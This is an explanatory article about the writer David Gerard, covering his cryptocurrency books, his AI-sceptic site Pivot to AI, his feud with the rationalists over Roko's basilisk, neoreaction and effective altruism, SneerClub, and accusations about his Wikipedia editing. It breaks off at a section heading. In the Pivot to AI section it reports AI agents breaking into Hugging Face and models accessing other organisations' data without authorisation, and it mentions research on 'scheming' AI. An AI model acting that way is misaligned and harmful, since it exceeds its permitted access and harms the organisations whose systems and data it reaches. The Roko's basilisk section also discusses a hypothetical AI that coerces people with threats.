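# David Gerard as a critic of the rationalists: RationalWiki, SneerClub and Wikipedia

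## Who David Gerard is and what he writes about technology

David Gerard, born in Perth in 1967, is an Australian systems administrator and writer who lives in London. He became known for attacking cryptocurrency in two books and a long-running blog, and since 2023 he has also attacked the artificial intelligence industry. He is one of Wikipedia's longest-serving volunteers and a persistent critic of the rationalists, an online community concerned with clear thinking and the dangers of advanced AI. People argue about him mostly because he mocked the rationalists in public while editing Wikipedia's coverage of them.

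The main dates in his public career are these:

- **2004:** becomes an administrator of the English Wikipedia, and later its volunteer press contact in Britain. By mid-2024 he has made more than 200,000 edits.
- **2008:** starts editing RationalWiki, a volunteer wiki that mocks pseudoscience and cranks.
- **2010 to 2014:** comments regularly on LessWrong, the rationalists' main site.
- **2011:** writes his first articles against bitcoin.
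- **2017:** publishes *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain*.
- **2020:** publishes *Libra Shrugged*.
- **2024:** is editing the news site Pivot to AI with the journalist Amy Castor.
- **July 2025:** resigns as a Wikipedia administrator.

### LessWrong, the rationalists and effective altruism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog. He had written a very long series of essays on cognitive bias, probability and how to change one's mind, and the readers they attracted came to call themselves rationalists. Their interests include prediction markets, life extension and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), but their main interest is AI. Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten superhuman AI, then concluded that a carelessly designed one could destroy humanity, and has argued so ever since.

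Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, using evidence and calculation. Rationalists joined it early, and the two groups share members, donors and a worry about AI. But many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and have little to do with LessWrong.

### Wikipedia's rules

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so disputes there tend to become disputes about what the rules allow. A statement in an article needs a *reliable source*, meaning a publication that other editors accept as support. An editor's own research doesn't count, however expert. Editors decide by discussion which publications qualify and keep a colour-coded list, with green for reliable, yellow for unclear, red for unreliable, and dark red for "deprecated" outlets, which editors may cite only in exceptional cases. A decision against an outlet settles many later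 disputes about articles, because editors can then remove citations to it without much discussion of each one.

*Neutral point of view* means that an article should give the significant views found in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. If newspaper coverage of a group is mostly negative, its members will find a neutral article uncomfortable to read.

A *conflict of interest* is an outside tie or dispute that could bias an editor's work on a subject. Under Wikipedia's guidance, editors with a conflict should disclose it and propose changes on the article's discussion page instead of making them. A strong opinion alone is not a conflict of interest, so it is hard to say whether a long public feud counts as one. Under a stricter rule for biographies, an editor in a significant dispute with a living person should not edit that person's article.

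*Administrators* are volunteers whom other editors have trusted with extra tools. They can lock or delete a page, or block an account. They can't rule on what an article should contain, where their opinion formally counts the same as any other editor's, and they mustn't use the tools in disputes they are involved in. An elected panel, the Arbitration Committee, can take the tools away. Long service also brings a kind of influence that doesn't depend on the tools.

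### *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain*

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers each keep a copy of, designed so that nobody can change old entries unnoticed. Bitcoin, which a person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched in 2009, was the first currency to run on one. Gerard describes the subject of his book *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017) as "not a technology story, but a psychology story", though most of the book is about what happened when people used the technology.

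One of Gerard's complaints about Bitcoin is how much electricity it uses. Bitcoin has no bank to decide which payments are genuine, so computers called miners race to solve a numerical puzzle that has no other use. The winner adds the next batch of payments to the ledger and collects new coins. When Bitcoin's price rises, it becomes worth using more electricity to win those coins. The network adjusts the puzzle's difficulty to keep batches arriving at a steady rate, so extra machines use more electricity without processing more payments.

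Theft is another problem. Enthusiasts told people to be their own bank. In *New Kids on the Blockchain*, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz (2018) sets out the argument that this requires security fit for a bank, which most people lack, and that a payment made by mistake or by a thief is gone for good. So people leave their coins with exchanges, which in bitcoin's early years were largely unregulated and often run by amateurs or crooks. *A Survey on the Security of Blockchain Systems* (2018) puts the value of the bitcoin stolen from Mt. Gox, once the largest exchange, at $450 million.

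Gerard's book also disputes the promises that bitcoin would end the abuses of finance and help people without bank accounts. Martin Walker, who reviewed the book for the LSE Business Review (2017), drew from it that the new markets had reproduced fraud, manipulation, insider trading and Ponzi schemes. He also thought Gerard's chapter on the poor would change the minds of readers who believed bitcoin was saving Venezuelans from starvation.

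Gerard's most technical criticism is of "smart contracts", programs that sit on a blockchain, hold money and pay it out when set conditions are met. He denies that they are contracts in the ordinary sense, because a contract rests on what the parties meant and a court can step in when the wording goes wrong, while a program on an unalterable ledger runs as written. He also denies that they are smart, because people are bad at tasks that demand perfection. Ethereum, the main platform for such programs, had a language modelled on JavaScript so that beginners could start easily. Gerard cites a May 2016 count of 100 machine-detectable bugs per 1,000 lines of contract code, against 15 in Microsoft's code. I would not rely on that comparison, since the two counts may well have used different methods.

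The broader point has firmer support. *A Survey on the Security of Blockchain Systems* reports that one research team found vulnerabilities in 8,833 of 19,366 existing Ethereum contracts, about 46%.

The book's best example is The DAO, a venture fund with no managers, whose investors would vote on where a smart contract sent their money. According to Gerard's *The DAO*, an extract from chapter 10, the fund opened on 30 April 2016 and took in over $150 million from 11,000 investors, including 14 per cent of all the ether (Ethereum's currency) in existence. Its creators advertised "the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code". Researchers warned of flaws in the design and called for a moratorium.

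On 9 June a programmer described a bug that affected many Ethereum contracts, including this one. A contract with the bug was like a cash machine that hands over the notes before it records the withdrawal, so a customer can empty it by making repeated requests before the first is recorded. On 12 June Stephen Tual, of the startup behind the fund, announced that no money was at risk. On 17 June an attacker used the bug to drain $50 million. Nobody could step in, because changing the code required two weeks' consensus among the participants. Ether fell from $21.50 to $15.

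The Ethereum Foundation then changed the software on 20 July to undo the theft. Several of its leading figures had a role or a stake in the fund. Dissenters kept the old ledger going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. Gerard concludes that code is law only until the big investors stand to lose money. The dilemma is real, because if the code is final, the $50 million belongs to whoever found the flaw in it, but if people can overrule the code, investors have to trust people again.

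Ethereum's defenders have an answer to part of this. CoinDesk, introducing an extract from a book by the reporter Matthew Leising, puts the loss at $55 million and points out that the attacker never broke Ethereum itself, only one badly written contract. Gerard partly concedes this, calling the bug a fault of the contract, but one the language had made far too easy to commit. The DAO is strong evidence of the harm irreversible mistakes can do, but weaker evidence that nobody could ever write a sound smart contract.

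Gerard's method is to look up the number that the publicity left out, and a smaller case shows it at its best. In 2015 the singer Imogen Heap released the song "Tiny Human" through Ethereum, and the press covered it heavily. Buyers had to set up a wallet, find an exchange, buy bitcoins and swap them for ether. Gerard found that the song had sold 222 copies at 60 cents each, for a total of $133.20.

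His second book, *Libra Shrugged*, is about Facebook's failed attempt to launch a currency called Libra and how central banks reacted.

### Reception, and the price of bitcoin

Reviewers liked the first book. Sue Halpern, in the New York Review of Books, called it "a sober riposte to all the upbeat forecasts about cryptocurrency", although Gerard (2018) wrote on his blog that her review was really a general article on bitcoin "with the books as flavouring". The BBC's *Tech Tent* (2017) found it "a very convincing takedown of the whole phenomenon". Walker's praise perhaps counts for more, because he had worked on products for R3, a blockchain consortium. He called the book the first "no holds barred" attack on the whole movement. Gerard corrected him in the comments, naming Jeffrey Robinson and David Golumbia as predecessors.

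Walker expected enthusiasts to complain of a lack of balance, and they did. One commenter who had read the book thought it neglected how the technology works. Another, who hadn't read it, said Gerard lacked the technical understanding to judge, and Gerard asked him to name an error.

The lasting objection to Gerard's mockery of bitcoin is how much its price has risen. Bitcoin cost around $6 when he began mocking it in 2011. EconoTimes, in *Bitcoin's Dec. 6 Market Reading* (2026), put it at $44,116 on the evening of 5 December 2026, US Eastern time. By then, $100 of bitcoin bought at the 2011 price would have been worth about $735,000.

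This is a serious answer to any claim that the craze was about to end. The BBC attributed roughly that view to Gerard in December 2017, when bitcoin was well below $20,000. Anyone who stayed out because of it missed a large gain. Fifteen years of demand are also hard to explain by psychology alone, because people who hold bitcoin as a store of value can say that holding it is how they use it.

But most of the book's claims aren't forecasts of the price. Gerard argues that bitcoin works badly as money, that its users lose their savings to theft and fraud, and that it hasn't helped the poor. All of that could be true of an asset that made its early buyers rich. Bitcoin's recent fall even supports the first claim, since few people would want their wages in something that loses value so quickly. Hostetler (2026), in *Current price of Bitcoin for December 2, 2026*, recorded a price of $59,818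 that morning and $91,288 a year earlier. Bitcoin lost about another quarter of its value in the next four days, which left it down by more than half in a year.

### Pivot to AI

Gerard moved on to AI with *Crypto collapse? Get in loser, we're pivoting to AI*, an essay in which he and Amy Castor described AI as "the same grift. And frequently the same grifters" (Castor and Gerard, 2023). The essay grew into a news site, Pivot to AI, modelled on *Web3 Is Going Just Great*, Molly White's chronicle of cryptocurrency disasters. In the podcast version, Gerard (2026) promises "the latest foolishness from the AI bubble, every weekday".

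Castor and Gerard's 2023 essay contains most of the position. They argue that "AI" is a marketing label for technologies that have little to do with one another. They describe ChatGPT as a hugely scaled-up autocomplete that strings together plausible words with no notion of truth, producing right and wrong answers in the same way. People credit it with a mind, they write, as they have done with chatbots since ELIZA in 1966. They also argue that investors who had backed cryptocurrency needed something new to sell, and that employers wanted cheaper labour. Their sharpest example is the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States, whose executives replaced helpline staff with a chatbot four days after the staff unionised. The bot gave callers harmful advice, and the association backed down.

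They say it is "not impossible" that AI might end humanity, but that current technology is nowhere near doing so and the scenarios come from science fiction. They think Yudkowsky is sincere but are suspicious of company heads such as OpenAI's Sam Altman. Altman told the US Senate that his product might threaten human existence and asked for a licensing system, while threatening to leave Europe over rules aimed at harms already happening. They argue that talk of doom advertises the product and draws attention away from the harm it is already doing.

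That argument about motives doesn't depend on the argument about ability, and one has held up better than the other. In 2023 Castor and Gerard wrote that the technology was at "the extremely unreliable chatbot level" and saw no reason why more data would make it think. Gerard's position had changed little by September 2025, when he wrote about OpenAI's published work on "scheming", the field's word for an AI that pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. His headline was "OpenAI fights the evil scheming AI! — which doesn't exist yet".

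Ten months later OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fowler (2026) reports in *Fragments* that Anthropic then checked its own models and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' data. Fowler likened this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and blamed the companies for not having sufficient controls. Such break-ins go far beyond autocomplete, whether or not they count as scheming. Gerard's point about motives is better supported. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that talk of AI "going rogue" suits the companies because it draws attention away from the people responsible.

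His emphasis has since moved towards finance. In an interview for the New Zealand podcast 1/200, *The AI Scam and the Coming Crash* (2026), he described AI as mainly an economic story about an industry that cannot cover its costs and a bubble that has to burst. His coverage of AI-written software has also shifted. In September 2025 he asked where all the little apps were if AI coding was so good. By June 2026 Pivot to AI's complaint was that the apps existed but nobody downloaded them.

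## Gerard's case against the rationalists, and their replies

Gerard used to like LessWrong. *Reliable Sources*, a long July 2024 article by TracingWoodgrains, who admits he is not neutral, quotes the early RationalWiki entry on LessWrong that Gerard created. Gerard found most of the site's essays very interesting and called Yudkowsky "smart and clueful", but he disliked "the personality cult of Eliezer Yudkowsky".

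Gerard joined LessWrong in October 2010 and posted more than 3,000 comments over the next few years. Most of them were friendly, but the site's jargon and politics annoyed him. The rationalist maxim "politics is the mind-killer" came from an essay in which Yudkowsky argued that people stop reasoning once they are trying to win for their side. Gerard thought the maxim shielded the site's libertarian assumptions from challenge. When someone brought up race and IQ at a meetup, he decided not to go to another. In the summer of 2013 he was complaining about "the racists, sexists and Libertarians" on LessWrong, and by early 2014 he found a lot of the site "utterly offputting and repellent".

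Gerard kept the complaint about a cult but dropped most of the praise. On the server awful.systems, he has summed up rationalism as a "cult incubator". An article in Asterisk, a magazine sympathetic to the movement, partly supports his view. Several people interviewed for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* said that Yudkowsky's essays supply the raw material for a cult, because they promise that anyone who learns the art of thinking can join a small elite shaping humanity's future. But the article describes Yudkowsky as uninterested in running a cult and distant from the groups that rationalists set up. RationalWiki's editors had also softened their criticism. In the 2021 text of their article *LessWrong*, they wrote that the appearance of a cult had faded, though the like-mindedness hadn't, and they praised users for changing their minds when they met a good argument.

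The same editors make a more substantial complaint about money. Yudkowsky's nonprofit, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), told donors that nothing mattered more than its work on safe superintelligence and, according to RationalWiki, once claimed to save eight lives per dollar. In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell found that the institute argued its case poorly and didn't engage with mainstream AI research. It advised against giving to the institute. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell later retreated from that view.

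### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't done enough to bring it about. Another user compared the idea to a picture in a science fiction story that kills whoever looks at it, and people came to call it Roko's basilisk. Gerard predicted that the episode would appear in every history of the site. According to TracingWoodgrains, he later edited RationalWiki's article about it hundreds of times, though other volunteers wrote it too.

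In that article, *Roko's basilisk*, the editors take the argument apart into its premises. The main ones are these:

1. People will build a superintelligent AI that shares human values. Roko's AI isn't malicious. It is the one Yudkowsky's institute hoped for, which would pursue what humanity would want on reflection.
2. The AI adds up benefits and harms and chooses the best total. More than 150,000 people die every day, so each day's delay in building it is very costly, and frightening a few people into donating would be a small price for an earlier start.
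3. The AI can work out what a particular person from the past was like, in enough detail to run a simulation of them.
4. A simulation of you is you. Otherwise you have no selfish reason to fear what happens to it.
5. The AI can influence you with a threat before it exists.

The idea of a threat from the future comes from Yudkowsky's work on a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A near-perfect predictor offers you a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. Since the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes seems to gain you $1,000 whatever the closed one holds. But people who take only the closed box get $1 million, while those who take both get just $1,000. Under Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory," you should take only the closed box, because your choice and the prediction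 of it are results of the same calculation.

Roko applied this to blackmail. Suppose you can predict that the AI will punish people who didn't donate, and the AI can work out that you predicted it. Then its policy affects what you do today, even though the two of you never communicate. Someone who has never thought about the AI can't make the prediction, so the AI has no reason to punish them. This is why just reading the argument was supposed to put you in danger.

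Roko's proposed escape relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. If you buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to give any winnings to AI research, some version of you will win and pay the debt.

According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, which gives the rationalists' side, Roko concluded that nobody should build the kind of AI Yudkowsky had described, because it would turn on the people who had helped it. He was not raising funds for Yudkowsky. RationalWiki's editors at first thought he was promoting the project, but by 2021 they acknowledged that he had partly meant to point out a flaw in it.

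Yudkowsky responded furiously, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot," and said that only thinking about such blackmailers in detail could give them a reason to carry out the threat. Within four hours he had deleted the post and all the comments. He then banned the subject, and the ban lasted until October 2015.

The ban made the idea famous. *Slate* ran an article about it, and the musician Grimes named a character after it in a video. RationalWiki's editors say that she and Elon Musk got together over the basilisk, and Gerard's profile on awful.systems introduces him as "the guy who got Elon and Grimes to hook up". The ban also led frightened LessWrong readers to write to RationalWiki for help, because they couldn't discuss the idea on LessWrong and Yudkowsky had deleted the rebuttals along with the post.

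RationalWiki's editors grant that neither Yudkowsky nor LessWrong endorses the basilisk, but say that both advocate "almost all of the premises that add up to it". They call the ban a "spectacular failure at community management". They point out to worried readers that every extra condition makes a story less likely. Even if each of the five premises above had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 3%. You also have no reason to think Roko's AI is more likely than one that punishes people who did donate.

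Rationalists reject the argument as well, and according to the Alignment Forum account, most commenters did so at the time. Once the AI exists, torturing anyone uses up resources and can't change the past. Yudkowsky adds that a blackmailing AI would do best if you believed the threat and it never carried it out. To be sure it would carry out the threat, you would need to know in great detail how it reasons, and he thinks nobody on Earth knows that. He defends the ban as a general policy on hazardous information: people shouldn't spread ideas that might harm whoever hears them, even to explain why one version fails. But he admits that yelling at Roko was foolish, and he has called removing the post "a huge mistake".

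The surviving text from 2010 supports part of each side's story. Roko wrote that the AI might punish donors who gave less than all their disposable income, and that the idea had given someone at the institute terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky wrote that the post "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things", so critics are right that he treated it as dangerous. He didn't say that Roko was correct, and he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try would know enough to expose themselves to blackmail. He later said that Roko's scenario had been obviously wrong to him, but in his deletion notice he wrote only that the ideas being false was "hopefully the case". He says he was worried about other versions of the argument.

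The posts don't support the claim about LessWrong's users that an anonymous editor added to RationalWiki a few months later: "Yes they really do believe that." In a 2016 survey of current and former users, 1,275 of the 1,606 who answered (79%) said they had never felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Another 189 had, but said they worried about everything, and the remaining 142 (9%) had felt anxious about it without saying that. RationalWiki's editors take this as a sign of ongoing concern, but the question was whether people had *ever* felt anxious. It is strange for a thought experiment to have troubled that many people, but people can be anxious about things they don't believe.

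### Neoreaction

Gerard's other main charge is that the rationalists are linked to neoreaction, an anti-democratic internet movement. It began in 2007 with a blog by the programmer Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug and wanted a return to hierarchy and rule by one man. Most of Gerard's evidence for the link is in RationalWiki's article *Neoreactionary movement*, which he has worked on since early 2014. Yarvin commented extensively on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before he founded LessWrong. Michael Anissimov, a prominent neoreactionary, had worked at Yudkowsky's institute. According to the article, LessWrong was for a long time the only place to encounter these ideas without stumbling on a neoreactionary blog.

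They say neoreactionaries felt welcome because users avoided ordinary politics but would discuss almost anything else calmly, including race and intelligence. In their article on LessWrong, the editors even write that neoreactionaries "largely incubated" there and on Overcoming Bias. The critic Elizabeth Sandifer, a friend of Gerard's, claims in Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* that rationalists and neoreactionaries "intersect" somewhat heavily, and points to the name of Anissimov's blog, More Right.

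Anissimov's account to TracingWoodgrains doesn't fit the word "incubated". He started volunteering at the institute in about 2002, at nineteen, and began reading Yarvin's blog around 2008. He kept quiet about it at work because he feared losing his friends, whom he described as typical Berkeley liberals. He spoke openly only after the institute let him go in 2012. He then tried to win rationalists over, found them uninterested and had to make new friends. He has an obvious interest in sparing his old colleagues. But if he is right about the order of events, he learned his politics from Yarvin, and his job at the institute is little evidence of its politics.

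Rationalists also point to a survey in which fewer than 2% of LessWrong users called themselves neoreactionaries. Yudkowsky rejected neoreaction and told people to block its members and delete their comments. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and probably the most popular rationalist writer after Yudkowsky, wrote a very long rebuttal, the *Anti-Reactionary FAQ*. RationalWiki's editors acknowledge the rejection and the rebuttal, and rely on Alexander's FAQ when they say that neoreactionaries' checkable claims are often false. Yarvin was hostile in return, calling LessWrong "Less Wrongthink".

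This is strong evidence against the idea that rationalists were neoreactionaries, or that their leaders sympathised. It is weaker evidence on whether LessWrong gave neoreaction an early audience, because a small minority can post a great deal and a survey of users' beliefs doesn't measure what they read there. LessWrong's *Criticisms of the rationalist movement* describes neoreaction as "notoriously adjacent" to the community.

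One reader told TracingWoodgrains that he had understated the link. The reader argued that even if the two groups once kept apart, they no longer did, and cited Manifest, a 2024 forecasting conference popular with rationalists, and the party Yarvin held after it. Going to Yarvin's party doesn't mean sharing his politics, but it is a real social tie, and very different from following Yudkowsky's advice to block these people. It is weak evidence about LessWrong ten years earlier, when Gerard first made the charge.

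### Effective altruism

Gerard created RationalWiki's article on effective altruism in April 2014. He described the movement as "well-off libertarians congratulating each other" for choosing their charities well while doing rapacious jobs, and "never in any way questioning the system" behind the problems they paid to relieve. He also saw effective altruism as a way to promote the libertarian belief that charity is better than government.

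His main target was "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The standard defence, given in the EA Forum's *Earning to give*, is that salaries vary so much that someone in a lucrative career can often pay for at least one charity worker as capable as themselves, and that money can go to whichever cause needs it most. In 2014 William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, argued that large enough donations might justify even a morally doubtful job, since somebody else would otherwise take it and do much the same harm.

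Gerard's criticism is strongest against MacAskill's version. If a harmful job is excusable because someone else would take it, so is nearly every harmful job that pays well. Other prominent effective altruists disagreed with MacAskill about this, and by 2020 effective altruists were writing in the movement's own literature that its close association with earning to give was a mistake.

Gerard's charge that effective altruists never question "the system" is harder to settle. They can answer that their method doesn't exclude politics, since they should fund a campaign for a new law if it does more good per pound than buying malaria nets. But a campaign's effects are much harder to measure than the number of nets bought, so a movement that asks for numbers will tend to choose the nets. Gerard's "never" is too strong, but this tendency is fair to criticise.

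A few effective altruists tried to answer him on RationalWiki itself. One added more of the movement's own perspective to the article, and Gerard undid the change. Kelsey Piper, later a journalist at Vox, also tried, but a different editor undid her change, and the effective altruists gave up. The article grew milder anyway. The 2021 version of *Effective altruism* patiently explains earning to give as a way to pay others to solve more problems than you could alone.

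After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, Gerard had a much better example than any he had in 2014. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known person earning to give, and he had stolen his customers' money. In a thread on social media, Gerard went through the movement's reasoning step by step. He agreed that some charities work better than others, and that people in rich countries owe more to the poor than they give. He objected only at the step of ranking every charity in the world on one objective scale ("wait what").

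Gerard (2023), in *Ineffective altruism*, was kinder to ordinary members than he had been in 2014, when he presented them as smug. He described FTX's relationship with effective altruism as affinity fraud, in which a swindler wins people's trust by posing as one of them. He wrote that the movement's dedicated people "were cheated as badly by Sam Bankman-Fried as any FTX creditor was", but he still blamed those running it.

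### SneerClub

Much of the hostility to rationalists that Gerard shares is found on SneerClub, a forum for mocking them. LessWrong's *Sneer Club* dates the forum to 2016 and suggests that its founders came from a Reddit forum devoted to bad philosophy. The name comes from a comment in which Yudkowsky described "sneer clubs" as groups who enjoy picking on designated targets. "Bullies, in a word," he wrote, and guessed that RationalWiki had started as a sneer club. SneerClub's members put his comment in their sidebar.

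A second SneerClub opened on awful.systems between April and October 2023. Morris (2023) reported in *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark* that moderators shut nearly 7,200 Reddit forums that June to protest the company's plan to charge some outside apps for access. The protest is the most likely reason for the second forum, though the only evidence is the timing. The Reddit forum is still active, and the newer one links to it as "our twin". Gerard posts regularly in the awful.systems SneerClub and moderates Buttcoin, a forum on the same server for mocking cryptocurrency.

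The usual SneerClub post links to a rationalist's writing and makes fun of it. The quality varies a lot. One user did the kind of work a reporter might do, going through tax returns and court filings to find out who had paid for Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference centre in Berkeley. Others swap gossip about named people's sex lives. After an attack on a house in April 2026, a user wrote that the attacker was "extremely likely" to be a LessWrong reader, then added that not much else seemed to be known. The sidebar reads "This is sneer club, not debate club", with an exception for amusing debate. It also includes an instruction not to argue with "race scientists", whom the moderators ban.

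Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher and a target of SneerClub, admitted in his February 2019 blog post *De-sneering my life* that he had spent hours every week reading the forum and had lain awake wondering why two thousand strangers hated him. He thought he was partly looking for proof that society despises nerds, and SneerClub kept supplying it. The members noticed and mocked him for that too, though they also begged him to stop reading. Looking at what they posted elsewhere helped him stop and left him feeling more pity than fear. One of his most persistent attackers had insulted the mathematician Michael Atiyah in a memorial thread a few days after Atiyah's death.

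The best defence of sneering came from a reader who replied to Aaronson. Aaronson had looked at the "Culture War" thread, a huge weekly discussion on the Reddit forum for Scott Alexander's blog. He found racist comments there, but often calm rebuttals below them, and he thought that was worth preserving. The reader had written some of those rebuttals during more than two years of arguing with white nationalists in the thread. "We lost that debate," the reader answered, because the racists were more numerous and had endless time, while the liberals had better things to do and left. If patience and numbers decide who wins an argument, refusing to have it can be sensible. The reader now found SneerClub "cathartic".

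But the rule against debate also protects mistakes. Another commenter pointed out that anyone can make a large group look bad by picking its worst quotes, and said that SneerClub's moderators delete replies from people who object. RationalWiki's treatment of the basilisk suffered from a similar lack of discussion. Its editors misunderstood Roko's purpose, while Yudkowsky's ban kept the people who could have corrected them from discussing it. In 2013, when Yudkowsky and Gerard were still on good terms, Yudkowsky criticised RationalWiki's article on cold fusion at length and told Gerard that "the right to mock has to be earned, not stolen".

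Sneering did help to close the Culture War thread. Aaronson had urged Alexander to separate the thread from his name, because it gave SneerClub an endless supply of material to use against him, and in early 2019 Alexander had the moderators close it. The discussion continued on a separate forum. Alexander had misgivings about the decision. Aaronson praised it for taking a weapon away from the sneerers, but did not concede that they had been right about the thread.

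## The accusation that he used Wikipedia against the rationalists

Gerard was free to mock the rationalists on SneerClub, but Wikipedia's editors are supposed to write neutrally. In July 2024 TracingWoodgrains accused him of pursuing the quarrel there too. The article, *Reliable Sources*, alleges that Gerard used his knowledge of Wikipedia's rules to make its coverage of people he disliked as unflattering as he could. He allegedly argued over which publications editors should trust, deleted material that relied on the others, gave journalists material about his opponents, and then defended citations to the journalists' articles. In the case of LessWrong, he allegedly helped create the source himself.

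Tracing Woodgrains is a pen name. In *Podcast #256*, an interview for the magazine Quillette, Italia (2024) introduces him as Jack Despain Zhou, a law student and independent writer who used to do research for the podcast *Blocked and Reported*. He worked mainly from archived discussions and Wikipedia's page histories, which permanently record who made each edit and let readers check his account of the edits. He also interviewed dozens of people, some of them off the record, and readers can't check those interviews. Gerard declined to comment, saying it wouldn't be a productive use of his time and that Tracing Woodgrains could surely "cobble together something from the extant public records".

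TracingWoodgrains calls himself a close onlooker with strong opinions. He has many rationalist friends and had wondered for years whether Gerard would turn on him. A harshly critical Guardian report on Manifest, a forecasting conference he had attended, finally prompted him to write. Gerard had boasted of supplying background for the report.

TracingWoodgrains tells the history as a "breakup story", in which Gerard loved the early internet, felt betrayed by what it became and made LessWrong his scapegoat. Even some rationalists who welcomed the article doubted this explanation. One warned that offline events, which no archive would show, might explain Gerard's behaviour just as well. Another, who had dealt with Gerard online for a couple of years, thought the article's account of the Wikipedia edits was thorough but still found him mystifying after reading it. TracingWoodgrains replied that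 he had marked his opinions as opinions.

### How neoreaction got into the LessWrong article

In 2010 Gerard set up Wikipedia's page for LessWrong as a redirect to the page on Yudkowsky. When some LessWrong users wanted a proper article in March 2014, he warned them that having one "is a curse", but they wrote one anyway.

For years the article made only a passing remark that writers about "online monarchists and neo-reactionaries" had mentioned the site. A 2013 overview of neoreaction on the news site TechCrunch supported that much, noting that adherents "crop-up on tech hangouts like Hacker News and Less Wrong". TracingWoodgrains considers this accurate.

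In 2016 Gerard began defending the remark, then expanded on it. When an editor tried to remove it, he stopped them. The same editor then tried to put it in proportion by listing subjects that came up more often on LessWrong. Gerard demanded reliable sources for the list and said neoreaction was one of the two things the site was famous for in the wider world.

He then added a source of his own. TracingWoodgrains presents it as circular sourcing, in which outside writers repeat a claim from a wiki or its author and an editor then cites them as independent support. The steps were these:

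1. From early 2014 Gerard worked on RationalWiki's article about neoreaction. One of his first edits connected the movement to LessWrong through Michael Anissimov.
2. Elizabeth Sandifer wrote *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book of essays. In May 2016 Gerard advertised her crowdfunding campaign and said he had spent six months "researching, editing, copyediting and helping with the publicity". According to TracingWoodgrains, who reproduces the passages, Sandifer thanks Gerard for pointing her to the sources she needed and cites RationalWiki's article on Roko's basilisk in a footnote.
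3. In September 2016 Adam Riggio published an essay about the book in the *Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective*. He wrote that Yudkowsky "counts many reactionaries among his fanbase despite finding their racist politics disgusting".
4. Gerard cited Riggio's essay in Wikipedia's LessWrong article, in support of the passage on neoreaction.

There is documentary evidence for each step, but less evidence that one claim travelled through all four. Sandifer's footnote cites the article on the basilisk, while the claim that reached Wikipedia was about neoreaction. She also says she had other informants, citing "the accounts of numerous people who were active in the community" on Eruditorum Press. Riggio may have taken his sentence from her book or formed the view himself. TracingWoodgrains writes that Gerard and Sandifer "got another friend to review the book", but later calls Riggio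 only a friend of a friend and doesn't say who asked Riggio to write anything.

Even if nobody planned it, Gerard shouldn't have added this citation himself. By his own account he had spent six months working on the book, and he was citing an essay about it against a community he was feuding with. He could have disclosed his part in the book and proposed the citation on the discussion page. A reader who followed the footnote would have found an essay in an academic forum and had no reason to think the person citing it had helped research the book.

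According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard returned to LessWrong in 2017 to answer this, saying that if the sources he added referred back to him, it was because he was an expert on the subject. That can be a fair reply, since experts do get quoted. But Wikipedia's rule against editors' own research would mean little if an editor could get around it by citing a friend's book.

RationalWiki's editors were also careful about the claim. In the 2021 text of *Neoreactionary movement*, they wrote that neoreactionary ideas were "of no importance to Yudkowsky's", though his ideas had helped to form neoreactionary ones.

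Over the next few years Gerard gave neoreaction its own section in the Wikipedia article and added two more sources. One was an article on the right-wing site Breitbart, in which Milo Yiannopoulos and Allum Bokhari claimed that neoreaction grew out of debates on LessWrong. Breitbart was a strange choice for someone so strict about other people's sources. The other source was an article in the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that made the same connection. TracingWoodgrains guesses that both articles drew on Gerard's work, but couldn't confirm it. Yiannopoulos didn't remember the context, and Bokhari hadn't replied by the time TracingWoodgrains's article came out. The German editors said that two editors and a proofreader had read the piece before publication, but that the seven-year-old notes for it no longer existed.

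Gerard's treatment of a user survey is harder to defend. When someone pointed out that neoreaction wasn't popular on LessWrong, he added the survey, which put its followers at under 2% of users. He then questioned the survey's reliability several times, and deleted it when he created the separate section. He had grounds for this, because a community's poll of itself is a weak source by Wikipedia's standards. But the charge stayed in the article after he had removed the one number that showed how few neoreactionaries there were.

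Several editors challenged the section in 2019. One, called PDVk, deleted it, arguing that all its sources had taken their content from earlier versions of the Wikipedia page or from RationalWiki. That claim was too broad, because TechCrunch published its overview before Gerard started on RationalWiki's article. In June 2016, three months before Riggio's essay, the website Fusion also reported that LessWrong had attracted some neoreactionary readers and commenters, although nobody has shown where Fusion got the idea. Gerard asked for proof, called PDVk a conspiracy theorist and appealed for help on Wikipedia's noticeboard for fringe theories, and the section stayed.

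The passage on neoreaction has since shrunk. In November 2026 Wikipedia's article said that LessWrong had attracted some people affiliated with neoreaction and that Yudkowsky strongly rejected the movement. Editors have also restored the survey result with a firmer source, the book *The International Alt-Right* (2020) by Patrik Hermansson and colleagues, which reported 28 neoreactionaries among 3,060 respondents, or 0.92%. They still cite Riggio's essay, but now for Yudkowsky's rejection of neoreaction.

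### The basilisk and the "nervous breakdowns"

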